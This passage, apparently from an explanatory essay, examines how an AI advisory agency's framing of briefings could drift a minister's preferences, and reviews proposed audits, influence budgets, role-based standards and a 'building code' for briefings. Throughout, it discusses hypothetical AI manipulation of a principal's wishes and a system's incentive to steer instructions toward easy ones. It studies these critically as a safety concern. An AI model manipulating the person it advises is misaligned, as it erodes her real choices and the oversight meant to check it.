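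Bounded influence is more relevant to framing and much harder to measure. When nobody can observe a preference directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing how people would act in a fixed situation. The auditor could give the minister the same set of imaginary outbreaks every year and record how often she gambles. Suppose she would have gambled 40% of the time every year if civil servants had written her briefings, but under the agency she gambles 45%, 50% and then 55% of the time. The differences from the baseline are 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, and their total of 30 counts against the agency's budget for influence.

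The 40% is the problem, because she has only one career. Randomly assigning similar officials to AI-written or human-written briefings would give an average effect, which might differ from the effect on her.

The formula has problems too. Kanwal and Tran set a second limit to control how fast preferences move, but as written it restricts their distance from the baseline. With a limit of 10 points, an overnight jump of 10 would pass, while a steady rise of 5 points a year would fail in the third year. The formula also compares expected preferences, so an agency that was as likely to make her bolder as more cautious, depending on which programme suited it, might not change the average at all.

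### Who would set the limits

Kanwal and Tran leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure distances and errors, how much change to tolerate and which baseline to use. They say these modelling decisions involve value judgments as well as facts. For an educational system, for instance, they suggest the right baseline might be a human tutor. They also say their five conditions aren't the only reasonable ones. The framework is a sketch, and they don't test it on people or AI systems.

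Their main criticism of ParetoUD is that it would probably recommend inaction too often. That may be true, but ParetoUD rejects inaction when another policy is better by one preference and no worse by the others. Their own framework avoids the problem by tolerating some influence, so the outcome depends on how much it allows. An agency with a large enough influence budget could move the minister from caution to boldness and remain within the rules.

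The agency clearly shouldn't set its own budget. The minister has the authority to set it, but if she does so after years of reading the agency's briefings, her answer may already reflect their influence. It would be better for her or the legislature to fix the limits before the agency starts work, and for the auditor to choose the measurements. This gives her some protection against the agency deciding what she wants, though it doesn't reveal her real wishes.

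### Judging the adviser instead of the wish

Some changes in preference are simply learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a film recommender whose user is still finding out what she likes. The system tries to infer her true preferences from her behaviour alone, which may be a poor guide to her tastes while she experiments. This is close to Plott's idea that people discover their preferences through practice, and it has the same limitation here, because the minister will see few outbreaks and so get little practice.

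Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept informed preferences as a partial solution but argue that it doesn't cover people whose values really change, because the new values need not be better informed or more rational than the old ones. They would instead judge an AI system by the standards of its role, so they would judge a general assistant by the ideal of a good assistant.

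They think developers already do something like this. People who rate a language model's responses usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they personally want. On this view, the ratings are evidence about a standard the system should meet.

They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one setting carries over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without claiming one option is best. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests. If the minister's agency met this standard, it would tell her the wording might affect her decision, show her both versions and carry out her order.

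Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose a way to remove a motive for manipulation. A system that adds up its successes across different instructions has an incentive to get instructions that are easy to satisfy. They would give the system preferences that are complete only within a fixed sequence of instructions. Once the minister had ordered the sure programme, the agency would prefer running it well to running it badly. But it would have no preference between running the sure programme on her order and running the gamble on her order, so it would gain nothing by steering her towards either. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. Even an agency with no preference about which order she gives has to choose some wording, which may influence her by accident.

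Role-based standards replace premise 1 by defining drift as a departure from good conduct instead of from the minister's wishes. The auditor can check whether the agency showed her both versions even if he doesn't know which programme she wanted. Checking whether the agency manipulated her is harder, because it requires a view about which influences are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society must decide such standards collectively. An agency could meet every standard and still receive an order that depended on which version the minister read first.

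### A building code for briefings

Decision researchers proposed standards for the process much earlier. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) argued that if people build many of their preferences when someone asks for them, researchers need a "building code" that identifies faults in how people construct a preference and gives guidelines for avoiding them. The code depends on whether the purpose is to predict a decision or to help someone make a good one. The agency would have to allow for the minister's likely errors if it were predicting her order, but should try to prevent them if it were advising her.

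Payne and colleagues' code builds on the comparison between architects and archaeologists that Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic made about environmental surveys. An early version of that work, their *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1992), describes an experiment that shows why a single overall value can be misleading. People compared the seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups gave almost the same multipliers. For a death caused by alcohol, the averages were 0.91 and 0.89, which imply values of about $910,000 and $8,900. People apparently had fairly stable views about which deaths were worse, but no sum of money in mind.

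Gregory and colleagues therefore set out criteria for judging the procedure. One is that it should cover all the dimensions of value that matter to people. Researchers must first find out what those dimensions are, then describe the options in those terms.

The "saved" briefing fails this test, because it leaves out deaths under the sure programme and says nothing about schools. To apply the rule, someone would ask the minister, and probably doctors and parents too, what matters in an outbreak before anyone drafts the options. The briefing might then contain this table:

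| What matters | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 200 | One-third chance of 600, two-thirds chance of none |
| Deaths | 400 | One-third chance of none, two-thirds chance of 600 |
| Chance of saving nobody | None | Two-thirds |
| Schools | Closed for a month | Open |

The table may still influence her. Two of its rows draw attention to the risk of saving nobody, and listing deaths first might have a different effect. Another of Gregory and colleagues' criteria is to exclude irrelevant considerations, but someone has to decide what is irrelevant. If the minister cares how each programme will affect her re-election, the agency might still leave that out on ethical grounds.

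An order based on this table has a better claim to guide the agency than one based on the "saved" briefing alone, because she considered more of what she cares about. This weakens premise 4 if a "real wish" means the answer with the best claim to guide the agency, but not if it means a ranking she held before reading, since under the building code's assumptions she may not have had one.

There is little evidence that such a code works. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports a test with two managers of oyster habitats. The managers first practised judging trade-offs with values the researchers supplied, then applied the method to a familiar decision, and finally used it on the habitats. The weights they gave their goals appeared free of the prominence effect, the tendency to rely too heavily on the most important feature when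 choosing. A test with two participants shows at most that the procedure is workable.

A building code also applies to only one decision at a time. The agency could send the minister a hundred briefings that each followed every rule, and she might still come to share its view of which risks are worth taking. To detect this change, the auditor would need something like Kanwal and Tran's limit on cumulative influence, and a record of how she responded to the imaginary outbreaks before the first briefing.
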